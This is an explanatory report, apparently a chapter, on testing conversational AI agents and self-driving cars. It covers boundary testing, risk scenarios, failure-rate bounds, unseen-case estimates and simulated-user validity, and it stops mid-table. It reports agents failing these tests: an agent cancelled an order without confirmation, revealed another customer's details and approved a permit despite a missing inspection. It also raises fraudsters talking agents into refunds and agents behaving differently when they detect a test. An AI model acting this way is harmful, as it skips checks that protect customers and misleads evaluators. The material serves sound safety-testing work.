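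### Testing the points where an agent should stop and check

An agent can do serious damage if it skips a check, such as confirming a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these checks workflow boundaries in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*. Their software, AgentEval, finds and tests them through the agent's chat interface, without access to the agent's code, instructions or tool calls.

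AgentEval first runs 12 to 16 conversations with the agent. A language model labels each of the agent's replies with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and AgentEval connects activities that followed one another. For one airline agent, this produced a map of 46 activities and 54 connections. AgentEval then goes through the activities and writes tests that repeat a conversation up to one of them and change one step. For the refund agent, a test might reach the point where the agent asks for confirmation and then have the customer change her mind.

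Lin and colleagues tested the four agents in τ³-bench over five rounds, with up to 50 boundary tests per agent in each round. The tests found real faults. For example, the retail agent cancelled a $360.55 order before asking for confirmation, in a test where the customer was going to withdraw the request. When another customer asked for an order that wasn't theirs, the agent refused but revealed the owner's user ID and part of the delivery address.

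The tests covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 different boundaries per agent. These numbers can't be turned into a coverage percentage because nobody has a complete list of each agent's boundaries. They also can't exceed 50, the maximum number of tests, so they mainly show that few tests were duplicates.

Covering more boundaries did not lead to a proportionate increase in faults found. Across the four agents, AgentEval covered about 170 boundaries per round, compared with 127 for a method of writing tests for randomly chosen points in the recorded conversations. AgentEval found an average of 8.6 confirmed faults per round, compared with 7.8 for the random method, and results varied considerably between rounds.

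The failures also need human review. One language model judged each conversation, and another, with access to the agent's code and tool calls, checked the verdict. Both models marked 81 boundary tests as failures, but people confirmed a fault in only 43. Lin and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 3% to 7%, but these rely on the second model's verdicts and are probably too low.

AgentEval can also miss faults. When Lin and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the agents' instructions, it detected an average of 28 of 32. It detected only 17 of 29 errors in the tools, partly because some agents worked around them. The judge reads only the conversation, so it can't detect a tool that silently refunds the wrong amount. The refund agent's owners could catch this by also comparing the database with the expected result.

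### Generating scenarios from a list of risks

Testers can also start from a list of ways an agent might cause harm. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) defines 16 types of risk, including misleading information, exceeding permissions and drifting from the original goal. Experts wrote seven scenarios for each type, and GPT-5.4 used them as examples to write 100 more. A second language model scored the new scenarios for quality, and software selected 60 of each type while limiting similar ones. Including the experts' examples, there were 67 scenarios per type and 1,072 in total.

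In each scenario, a language model plays a user who puts pressure on the agent for up to four turns, and simulated tools respond to the agent's actions. In one scenario, the agent handles building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but the original records show that it still needs another fire-safety inspection. The user cites a deadline and urges the agent to rely on the summary. The agent checks the records, ignores the missing inspection and moves the permit to final approval.

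Jia and colleagues tested 12 models and found unsafe behaviour in 47.1% of runs on average. The rate was below 10% for the two safest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. Among the types of risk, misleading information had the highest unsafe rate, at 77.9%.

Two people rated 160 of the 960 generated scenarios from one to five on realism, accuracy of the risk label and suitability of the tools. In 95.9% of their assessments, every category scored at least three. The sample had ten scenarios of each type, taken in the order the filtering left them and not at random, so it may not represent the rest.

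People agreed less often about whether the agents had behaved safely. In a separate check of 160 conversations, two people gave the same verdict on 80.0%. Individual human verdicts matched the automated judge's 78.1% of the time, and 85.2% of the time when the two people agreed. This agreement is high enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 80%, but small differences between models may not be meaningful.

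Every scenario behind the 47.1% average contains a deliberate risk and a user who pushes the agent towards it, and all 16 types count equally regardless of how common they are. The average therefore does not estimate how often agents behave unsafely in real use. It also depends on how long the user keeps pushing. In a comparison of 180 scenarios, raising the turn limit from four to ten increased the unsafe rate from 43.3% to 49.4%.

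### What carries over to agents

Testers can generate rare cases for agents at least as easily as for cars. A language model can write a new simulated customer in seconds, and each method used for driving has an equivalent for agents. The shop could use complaints and payment disputes in place of crash reports. Near-misses could include conversations in which the software blocked an excessive refund or an employee corrected the agent before it caused harm.

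Searching is harder because there is usually no equivalent of time to collision to show how close a test came to failure. Suppose a customer asks for an undeserved refund in three ways and the agent refuses each time. One more word might have changed the agent's answer in one conversation, while nothing would have changed it in another, but the refusals look the same. Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem with methods that need to measure the distance between two states of a system, because it is unclear how to do this when the states combine many kinds of variable. The state of a conversation is also mixed, since it includes text, order records, dates and promises.

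The shop can partly replace this measure by repeating each test, as Hodge and colleagues did with the robot. If the agent wrongly pays in one of 50 attempts with one message and in six of 50 with another, that is a reason to continue the search from the second. This takes many runs, and it doesn't help if the agent fails so rarely that neither message produces a failure. Blocked tool calls are another useful signal. An agent that tries to refund €101 has come closer to breaking the rules than one that never tries, even though the software blocks the refund.

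Plausibility checks carry over only where the shop has facts to check a test against. Software can reject a test with an order that doesn't exist or a parcel that arrived before the customer bought anything. AgentEval's evaluation applied similar checks, and its banking tests were the least likely to pass, partly because they assumed records that weren't in the database. The shop has to rely on people to judge whether a message's wording seems realistic, as they did for ForesightSafety-SAGE. They can't judge how often customers send messages like it. The agent may also detect from an unrealistic message that it is being tested and behave differently.

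Failures found this way seldom lead to a real-world failure rate for agents, mainly because the frequencies of the test cases aren't known. The shop can count simple conditions in its records, such as customers with two orders, and apply importance sampling to those. For a conversation written by a language model, the correction requires the probability of that conversation both in real use and as an output of the model, and the shop usually can't estimate either.

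The shop can still use these tests to compare versions of the agent, which doesn't require real-world frequencies. Lee and colleagues developed a form of adaptive stress testing that looks for situations where a new system fails and an older one doesn't, and used it on software that prevents aircraft collisions. Before replacing the refund agent's model, the shop could run its most difficult conversations several times with both versions. If only the new version keeps paying customers who falsely claim that a colleague promised a refund, the shop has found a fault to fix before release, even if it doesn't know how many customers would make that claim.

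## Estimating what the tests have never met

Generated tests contain only situations that a person or a search method has come up with. A random sample of real use also lets testers estimate how much is still missing. The simplest such estimate concerns failures.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the shop checks 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no wrong refund. The agent's true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

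(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 3,000 conversations, the bound is 0.1%. If the shop has a million conversations a month, that would still allow up to 1,000 wrong refunds a month. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the shop would need 300,000 conversations without a failure. A single failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

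*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

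That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. More common events need far less driving. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so by the same formula about 3.9 million injury-free miles could support a claim about injuries. Kalra and Paddock still conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release with respect to deaths and injuries.

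The calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Strictly speaking, a developer who updates the software has to start counting again or show that the update makes no difference. The same applies when the shop replaces the model behind its refund agent.

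The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If the shop runs 100 simulated conversations 30 times each, it has 3,000 runs but only 100 situations. If none of the 100 involves a customer with two orders, the 0.1% bound doesn't apply to such customers.

### Judging whether every type has appeared

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) ask how much driving developers must record before they can assume that they have seen every type of scenario. They treat this as the coupon collector's problem, which is about how many football stickers a fan must buy to complete an album. Each recorded scenario is a sticker, and some are much rarer than others.

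Nobody knows how many types of scenario exist. Hauer and colleagues therefore add one hypothetical type, with a probability that the developer chooses, and scale down the probabilities of the known types so that the total stays at 100%. A program draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats the process many times to estimate how many scenarios are needed to see every type with, say, 99% probability. If the developer has already recorded more scenarios than that without finding another type, Hauer and colleagues consider the list complete for types at least as likely as the hypothetical one.

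In one invented example, a motorway has 45 known types and the hypothetical type has a probability of one in 10,000. The developer needs 46,561 scenarios for 99% confidence, so a database of 50,000 is large enough. If the hypothetical type has a probability of one in 100,000, the developer needs 512,982 scenarios.

The 3/n rule gives almost the same answers without a simulation. For a type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios, it requires 3,000 scenarios for 95% confidence. Hauer and colleagues' program required between 2,991 and 3,063 for three of their four sets of types. The hypothetical type was the rarest in these sets, so the others had usually appeared by the time it did. The fourth set already included types as rare as one in 10,000 and needed 46,007 scenarios.

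This kind of completeness limits how common each missing type can be, but not how common they are together. Suppose 1,000 types are missing from the shop's list and each occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The list includes every type that occurs at least once in 10,000 conversations, yet 1% of conversations belong to a type that isn't on it. Hauer and colleagues also acknowledge that the probability of the hypothetical type is hard to choose in advance, and that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

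Celin's master's thesis, *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (2019), written with the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses biologists' methods for estimating the number of species, which avoids having to choose that probability. These methods are related to the one Bhardwaj applies to an agent's paths. Celin first tried them on part of a driving database where the true number of types was known, and then on the whole database.

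### Estimating the share of unseen types

The shop may care less about the number of missing types than about how many customers they affect. The missing mass is the probability that the next conversation belongs to a type that hasn't appeared in the sample. The Good–Turing formula estimates it as:

missing mass ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of conversations

If a sample of 10,000 conversations contains 120 types that occur exactly once, an estimated 1.2% of new conversations will belong to types absent from the sample. In a month with a million conversations, that would be about 12,000, although many of them could share a type.

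The formula uses types seen once because a conversation of such a type would have been the first of its type for someone who had read only the other 9,999. This is true of exactly 120 conversations, so 120 in 10,000 is a reasonable estimate of how often the next conversation will be of a new type. On average, the formula overestimates the missing mass by at most 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points here.

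Alan Turing devised the method while working on the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good later forgot the details.

Chang and colleagues compare several ways to calculate the uncertainty. One of the most reliable in their simulations gives this approximate 95% interval, where f₁ is the number of types seen once and f₂ the number seen twice:

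f₁/n ± 1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n

If 40 types occur twice in the shop's sample, the interval runs from 0.92% to 1.48%, or about 9,200 to 14,800 conversations a month. If no type occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, though the true unseen share may be higher. For this case, Chang and colleagues give another interval that extends to about 3.7/n. With a sample of 10,000 conversations, up to about 370 conversations a month could still be of unseen types.

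These intervals are approximations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates an older guarantee that holds for any distribution of types. With 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, however, it only places the missing mass within about 5.1 percentage points of the estimate, so the shop's true figure could be anywhere from zero to 6.3%.

An agent may still handle a new type of conversation correctly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) divides a system's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-represented types and its accuracy on the rest, each weighted by its share of use. Suppose the refund agent handles 97% of familiar conversations correctly but only 60% of new ones. With a missing mass of 1.2%, its overall accuracy is still 96.6%. New types account for about 4,800 failures a month and familiar types for about 29,600, so the shop should work on the familiar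 types first unless failures on new types are much more serious.

### How the definition of a type changes the estimate

Like a coverage percentage, the estimate depends on how finely the types are divided. The shop could sort the same 10,000 conversations in several ways, with results such as these:

| Two conversations are the same type if they have | Types seen exactly once | Estimated missing mass |
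|---|---|---|
| The same kind of request | 0 | 0% |
| The same kind of request, customer state and state of the records | 120 | 1.2% |
| The same wording | 9,700 | 97% |

All of these figures are correct, but only the middle one is very useful. Under the broadest definition, a customer's claim that a colleague promised a refund counts as just another return. Under the narrowest, almost every message counts as new because people phrase things differently.

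Pal and colleagues found the same effect in recordings from movement sensors worn by two people. Sorting 1,533 five-second recordings by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each finer division put more of the same data into types with few examples.

They also report that about 95% of use falls into types with fewer than five examples, both in a finer division of another set of sensor data and in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They take the match as evidence of a general property of machine-learning systems, but this evidence is weak. A diagnosis has to account for about 1.8% of the 275 admissions to reach five examples, so a detailed list of diagnoses will produce a high figure in almost any hospital. The 95% also doesn't estimate the share of use in types that never appeared, because the calculation uses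 each type's observed share, which is zero for those types.

Poor sorting can also raise the estimate. If software treats "parcel stolen from porch" and "package taken from doorstep" as different types, each may count as seen once, when the shop has seen one type twice. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses related statistics to estimate how many useful prompt fragments a search has missed, and matches fragments by the words they share. That method would probably treat the two descriptions as different types, since they share only the word "from".

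Spangher and colleagues stress that their estimates cover only what their own sampling process hasn't yet found, not what every possible process would miss. For the same reason, the shop can't apply Good–Turing to test conversations written by a language model to estimate how often customers will raise something new. If only five types occurred exactly once in 10,000 generated conversations, the shop would learn that the model rarely produces a new type, but customers might still do so every day.

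### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman (2018), a self-driving safety engineer, argues that fixing the failures found in testing and then continuing to test may achieve very little. He compares two vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first meets a few kinds of surprise, while the second meets many kinds, each extremely rare. The second vehicle's surprises have a "heavy tail" distribution, in which many rare events add up to a substantial share of the total.

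The counts of surprises and of kinds seen once in this table follow from Koopman's figures:

| After one billion test miles | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds that exist | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises met during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds met | Practically all | About 1,000 (1%) |
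| Kinds met exactly once | Practically none | About 990 |
| Distance between surprises once all those found are fixed | Very large, as almost none remain | 1.01 million miles |

After both developers fix everything they find, the one facing 100 kinds of surprise has solved nearly the whole problem, while the one facing 100,000 has improved the vehicle by 1%.

Good–Turing helps distinguish these cases before anyone spends money on fixes. If nearly all the surprises in testing are of kinds seen only once, most future surprises will also be of new kinds. The shop could check this by sorting 1,000 of its agent's failures by cause. If 20 causes account for 990 of the failures, those causes are worth fixing, but if there are 950 different causes, the shop needs a different approach.

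Koopman's conclusion depends on the surprises being numerous and individually rare, and on each fix preventing only the kind of surprise that prompted it. He presents the heavy tail as a possibility and puts a question mark after the term in his slides. The example also assumes that every fix works. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doubts this for systems that learn the whole driving task from data, because developers may struggle to find training examples that remove an unwanted behavior.

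The argument is much weaker if a fix also prevents related surprises. If each of the 1,000 fixes prevented a different 50 of the 100,000 kinds of surprise, half would be gone and the distance between surprises would double to two million miles. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from observed cases to classes of unusual situations will help. Developers can measure how far a fix generalises by testing the new version on related situations that they didn't use to make the fix. Rerunning the original tests won't show this. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that a system corrected until it passes a fixed set of tests is free only of the faults those tests can find.

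A vehicle can also get safely through a situation it wasn't trained for if it detects that something is wrong and stops or asks for help. Koopman regards the remote assistants who advise robotaxis as the industry's answer to the heavy tail. For this to work, the car has to detect when it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and rarely make mistakes. Detecting the need for help is especially hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

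Nobody needs to eliminate every surprise. Koopman agrees that the remaining risk only has to be acceptable, though he thinks robotaxis are at least a decade from reaching that point without remote help, if they can reach it at all.

### Two Waymo recalls

Waymo has recalled its driving software over situations the cars handled wrongly, despite large-scale simulation and road testing. Two of these recalls show why it matters whether a failure comes from an unseen situation or a change to the system.

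The first concerned school buses. US drivers generally have to stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

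The fault appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, the software could treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and make the car drive on. Waymo identified the cause in October and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

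Tech Brew (2026) notes that many robotaxi problems, including the school-bus fault, don't count as edge cases because the situations are relatively common. Koopman defines edge cases more broadly, as any mistake that isn't due to faulty equipment, because the system must have had too little training for it. That definition makes it harder to distinguish a failure in a rare situation from one that an update caused in a common situation. The school-bus fault is better evidence for Strigini's point about change, because miles driven before August couldn't show how the new release would behave, even with a familiar bus on a familiar street.

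After the fix, a different failure led to a similar result. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Here the car did recognise that it needed help, but Koopman's condition that assistants rarely make mistakes did not hold.

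The second recall is closer to a true rare case. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the problem did not come from a single recent update.

Waymo responded on the same day by narrowing the conditions in which its cars may operate. While it developed a permanent fix, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This is a practical response to the heavy-tail argument, because one restriction can exclude many kinds of flood that the cars have never encountered. But passengers can't travel on those roads when it rains hard, and the restriction works only if the forecast and the map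 are good enough.

### What carries over to agents

The arithmetic applies to agents unchanged, and the data are easier to collect. With a million conversations a month, the shop could collect 46,561 conversations, the number in Hauer and colleagues' example, in about a day and a half. It can also draw a random sample from the whole month, whereas a driving company's recordings depend on where its cars happened to go.

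Sorting the conversations takes more work. At one minute each, a person would need about 167 hours to read 10,000 of them. A language model can do the first pass, but if it wrongly gave one conversation in 200 its own type, it would add 50 false one-offs and raise the estimate by half a percentage point. A person can check all 120 apparent one-offs in two hours. It is harder to find new types that the model has wrongly filed under existing ones, so the shop should also have people check a random sample of the remaining conversations.

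The calculations assume that traffic is stable, that trials are independent, and that people agree on when two conversations are of the same type. These assumptions hold less well for agents.

Road traffic also changes, so *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) calls for continued data collection after release. But a shop's traffic can change overnight when it launches a product, changes its returns policy or sends all customers the wrong invoice. The shop can check how much this matters by using October's sample to predict what share of November's conversations will be of new types. If the prediction is 1.2% and the actual share is 3%, either the traffic or the way conversations are sorted has changed, and the October estimate is out of date.

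Independence fails when one cause produces many conversations. Suppose 60 of the 120 customers with a one-off problem had each written twice. Their problem types would count as seen twice, and the estimate would fall to about 0.6%, although the shop had learned nothing more about its customers. Counting each customer's problem once avoids this. A courier strike is harder to deal with because hundreds of customers write about the same event. Sampling over several months reduces the influence of any single event.

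Robotaxis share this problem, as the San Francisco power cut showed. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman points out that a fleet lacks the independence of human drivers. Copies of an agent also share weaknesses, so if one misreads a new returns policy, the others probably will too.

The definition of a type is the weakest of the three for agents, because the shop has to write its own list of types. One workable rule is to start from the classes of permitted trajectories that Richard and colleagues propose, and to split a class when the agent handles some of its conversations well and others badly. Two people applying the rule to the same sample should mostly agree.

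Customers who want to deceive the agent undermine both stability and independence. Suppose the shop has checked 300,000 conversations without finding a wrong refund, which puts the bound at one in 100,000. A fraudster may try hundreds of messages until one persuades the agent to pay €100, and then send it from 200 accounts in one night. The shop loses €20,000 to a type of conversation that had never occurred. The bound and the Good–Turing estimate were both calculated correctly, but they apply only to customers who behave like those in the sample, and the fraudster deliberately behaves differently.

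Adversarial tests can find some of these messages first, but importance sampling can't turn the results into a rate, because nobody knows how often a fraudster will try them. The shop can still limit what an unknown trick would cost, for example by requiring a person to approve refunds once the agent has paid out €2,000 in a day. The limit has to be high enough for busy days, and it doesn't protect against wrong advice or promises.

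## Checking simulated roads and simulated customers against real ones

Simulated results apply to real use only if the simulated brakes, drivers and customers behave enough like real ones. In driving, engineers check this by running the same test in simulation and in reality and measuring the difference.

### How engineers check a driving simulator

A driving simulator combines several models. For the robotaxi, sensor models compute what the cameras and radar would detect, a vehicle model computes how the car responds to steering and braking, and an environment model covers the road, the weather and other traffic. The European Commission's 2022 regulation lets manufacturers validate these models separately, in combinations such as sensors with environment, and as a whole system. Checking only the individual models can miss errors in the software that connects them.

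To compare a model with reality, engineers run a scenario on a test track and again in the simulator. Suppose the vehicle model assumes that the robotaxi brakes at 7 m/s² on a damp road, but the real car manages only 6.5 m/s² on the track:

| Speed | Stopping distance on the track | Stopping distance in simulation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.34 m | 4.96 m | 0.38 m |
| 50 km/h | 14.84 m | 13.78 m | 1.06 m |

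If the engineers accept an error of up to half a metre, the model passes at 30 km/h and fails at 50 km/h. The error grows with the square of the speed, so a good match at 30 km/h can't justify simulated tests at 50 km/h. Manufacturers therefore have to list the scenarios they used for validation and the limits of each parameter. They also have to choose enough scenarios to show that the simulator will perform equally well in others. Track tests at 20, 30 and 40 km/h would support a simulated test at 35 km/h, but not one at 60 km/h.

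Manufacturers set the tolerance themselves and must justify it for the purpose of the test. According to guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), simulators differ too much for a common threshold to be practical. A simplification that suits one purpose can also make a simulation unsuitable for another. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, lets manufacturers assume perfect perception in its virtual tests of crash avoidance. Such a test can show whether the car would brake in time for a pedestrian it has detected, but not whether its cameras would detect the pedestrian.

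Simulated traffic is harder to check than simulated brakes, because no law of physics determines when a driver gives way. Engineers can compare simulated drivers with recordings of real ones, for example on how large a gap they accept before turning across oncoming traffic.

Regulators call the whole procedure credibility assessment, and UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers it for the new UN rules. The assessment looks at more than accuracy because real data for comparison are always limited. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer must also document where its data came from, who ran the simulator and which version they used. It must estimate the uncertainty in the results and add a safety margin based on that estimate. The approval authority can repeat tests with a real vehicle.

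How much evidence a simulator needs depends on how much rests on it. The JRC distinguishes four uses, adapted from a scheme for helicopters:

1. Developers use the simulation to learn about the system, and it earns no credit towards approval.
2. They use it to explore the system's behaviour and choose critical points to test.
3. It earns credit for part of the domain, with physical tests for the rest.
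4. It replaces the physical tests.

### Putting people in the customer's place

The refund agent's equivalent of a track test is a conversation with a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people in the US played the customers in τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks. Each task had three human conversations, from three separate groups of people. Then 31 language models played the same customers, with the agent (GPT-5.2) and the pass rule unchanged.

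The study combines its comparisons into the User-Sim Index, a simple average of six scores that runs from 0 to 100. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 rather than 100 because one group of people also differs from another.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition, punctuation | 87.4 | 45.1 |
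| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcomes | How often the agent succeeds, at five levels of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Scores for the agent in a survey after the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |

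Each of the first four scores averages several measurements. If a measurement has the value M for the simulated user and H for people, its score is:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, for a similarity of 6.7. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a similarity of 47.6.

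The simulated users were generally more cooperative than people and gave full information sooner. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed just a name and a postcode when the agent asked for them, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't know the order number, and finished in three. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip.

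This makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. A developer who relied on the most lenient simulated user would see a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, and would therefore miss about two in five failures.

### What a low index score means for a test

The index weights all six parts equally, but some may matter more to a tester than others. Communication style accounts for about 42% of the 16.7-point gap between people and DeepSeek-V3.1, and outcomes for only about 4%. For a shop that wants to predict its agent's pass rate, outcomes matter more than details of style such as dashes and thank-yous.

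One simulated user can match people's outcomes more closely than another yet have a worse index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's score on outcomes but had an index of just 60.3, while GPT-5.1 had a much better index, 73.5, but its outcomes were further from people's. The outcome score is also a coarse check, because it compares average success at each level of difficulty. A simulated user could match those averages while making the agent fail on different tasks from those that people find difficult.

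The 31 models don't include the leading ones of late 2026. More capable models might play customers better, but in this study, greater general ability didn't reliably help outside the GPT series. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

The human participants are an imperfect reference too. They were playing a part, so they had no money at stake and had to look up what they were supposed to want. The researchers also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which a participant played the part badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a check of 51 conversations, this filter rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. Real shops have to deal with customers who ignore half the question, so the gap between simulated and real customers may be wider than the study found.

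Replacing the simulated customers with people also exposed problems with the pass rule. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the rule marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. Either judgment could be wrong. For example, a customer who receives a refund the shop didn't owe will probably report a success. But a shop that validates only its simulated customers could miss that its pass rule measures the wrong thing.

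### Which model plays the customer, and which customers it resembles

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a second study of τ-bench, first changed only the model that played the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shop that upgraded its simulated customer and its agent in the same week could credit the agent with a nine-point improvement that came entirely from the customer.

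Seshadri and colleagues then recruited participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. A task's level was the agent's success rate in five simulated runs, so there were three tasks at 0%, three at 20% and so on up to 100%. Each person completed four tasks. The study measures how well the simulation predicts results with people as:

calibration error = sum over all levels of (share of human conversations at that level × |success with people − success with simulated users|)

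For the US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of human conversations on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks could come from having only five simulated runs. An agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts will still fail five in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks at the 0% level probably had a true success rate above zero. The shortfall at the 60% level is harder to explain this way.

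The simulation was a worse guide to some groups than to others. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Participants | Agent's success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |

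The two columns measure different problems. Indian participants had the second-highest success rate, but they tied with speakers of African American Vernacular English for the largest simulation error. Speakers of African American Vernacular English also had the lowest success rate. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 39.4% of their tasks, compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English. This difference remained statistically significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

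The evidence on calibration errors is weaker. With about 40 people per group, each difficulty level has only about 27 human conversations. Chance can easily move a success rate by ten points in a sample that small, so some of the difference between 13.0 and 18.9 may be noise.

Comparing only overall success rates can also hide errors on individual tasks. The simulated success rate over the six levels was exactly 50% because of how the levels were defined. This was close to the 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, yet the calibration error for those speakers was 11.7 points. The simulation was too pessimistic on some tasks and too optimistic on others, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the average.

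A simulation can also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. The agent alone was at fault in 22 of the simulated conversations and 11 of the human ones, while the customer alone was at fault in 18 of the simulated conversations and 28 of the human ones. People misunderstood questions or left out part of the task. This was probably partly because they were playing a role, since a real customer seldom forgets which item is broken. But real customers do misread instructions, and a developer who saw only the simulated failures might spend months on the agent's tool calls when the agent needed to ask clearer questions.

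Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and human conversations had similar numbers of turns and words per turn, but the User-Sim Index study found most simulated users too wordy. Both studies found simulated users too polite.

### Simulated and real conversations at a bank

Both studies used invented shops and paid participants. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, compared simulated conversations with those of its own customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries and arranges replacement cards.

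The simulation software, Snowglobe, starts from a description of the agent and its tools, and can also learn from past conversations. It plans which requests and customer styles to include, creates simulated customers to match, and has them talk to the agent. When the agent calls a tool, a language model generates a result in the right format that is consistent with earlier ones, so the agent never uses the bank's real systems. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and most of the others work for Nubank.

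The simulated customers were easy to tell from real ones:

| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with 50 customer words or fewer | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| Conversations with 200 customer words or more | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Median number of customer words | 19 | 111 |
| Conversations with at most two customer messages | 36.8% | 16.4% |

A quarter of the simulated conversations stopped at exactly eight customer messages, because the software allowed no more. Seven Nubank experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations without knowing which were which. They classified 77 of the 100 correctly, when guessing would have given about 50.

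Alcobaça and colleagues then compared scores for four versions of the agent that had served real customers. For each version, GPT-4.1 mini applied five pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data, to 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations. The figures below are average failure rates, so lower is better. The last column comes from a simpler simulation, in which they just instructed a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to play the customer and the tools.

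| Version | Real | Snowglobe | Snowglobe minus real | Simpler simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
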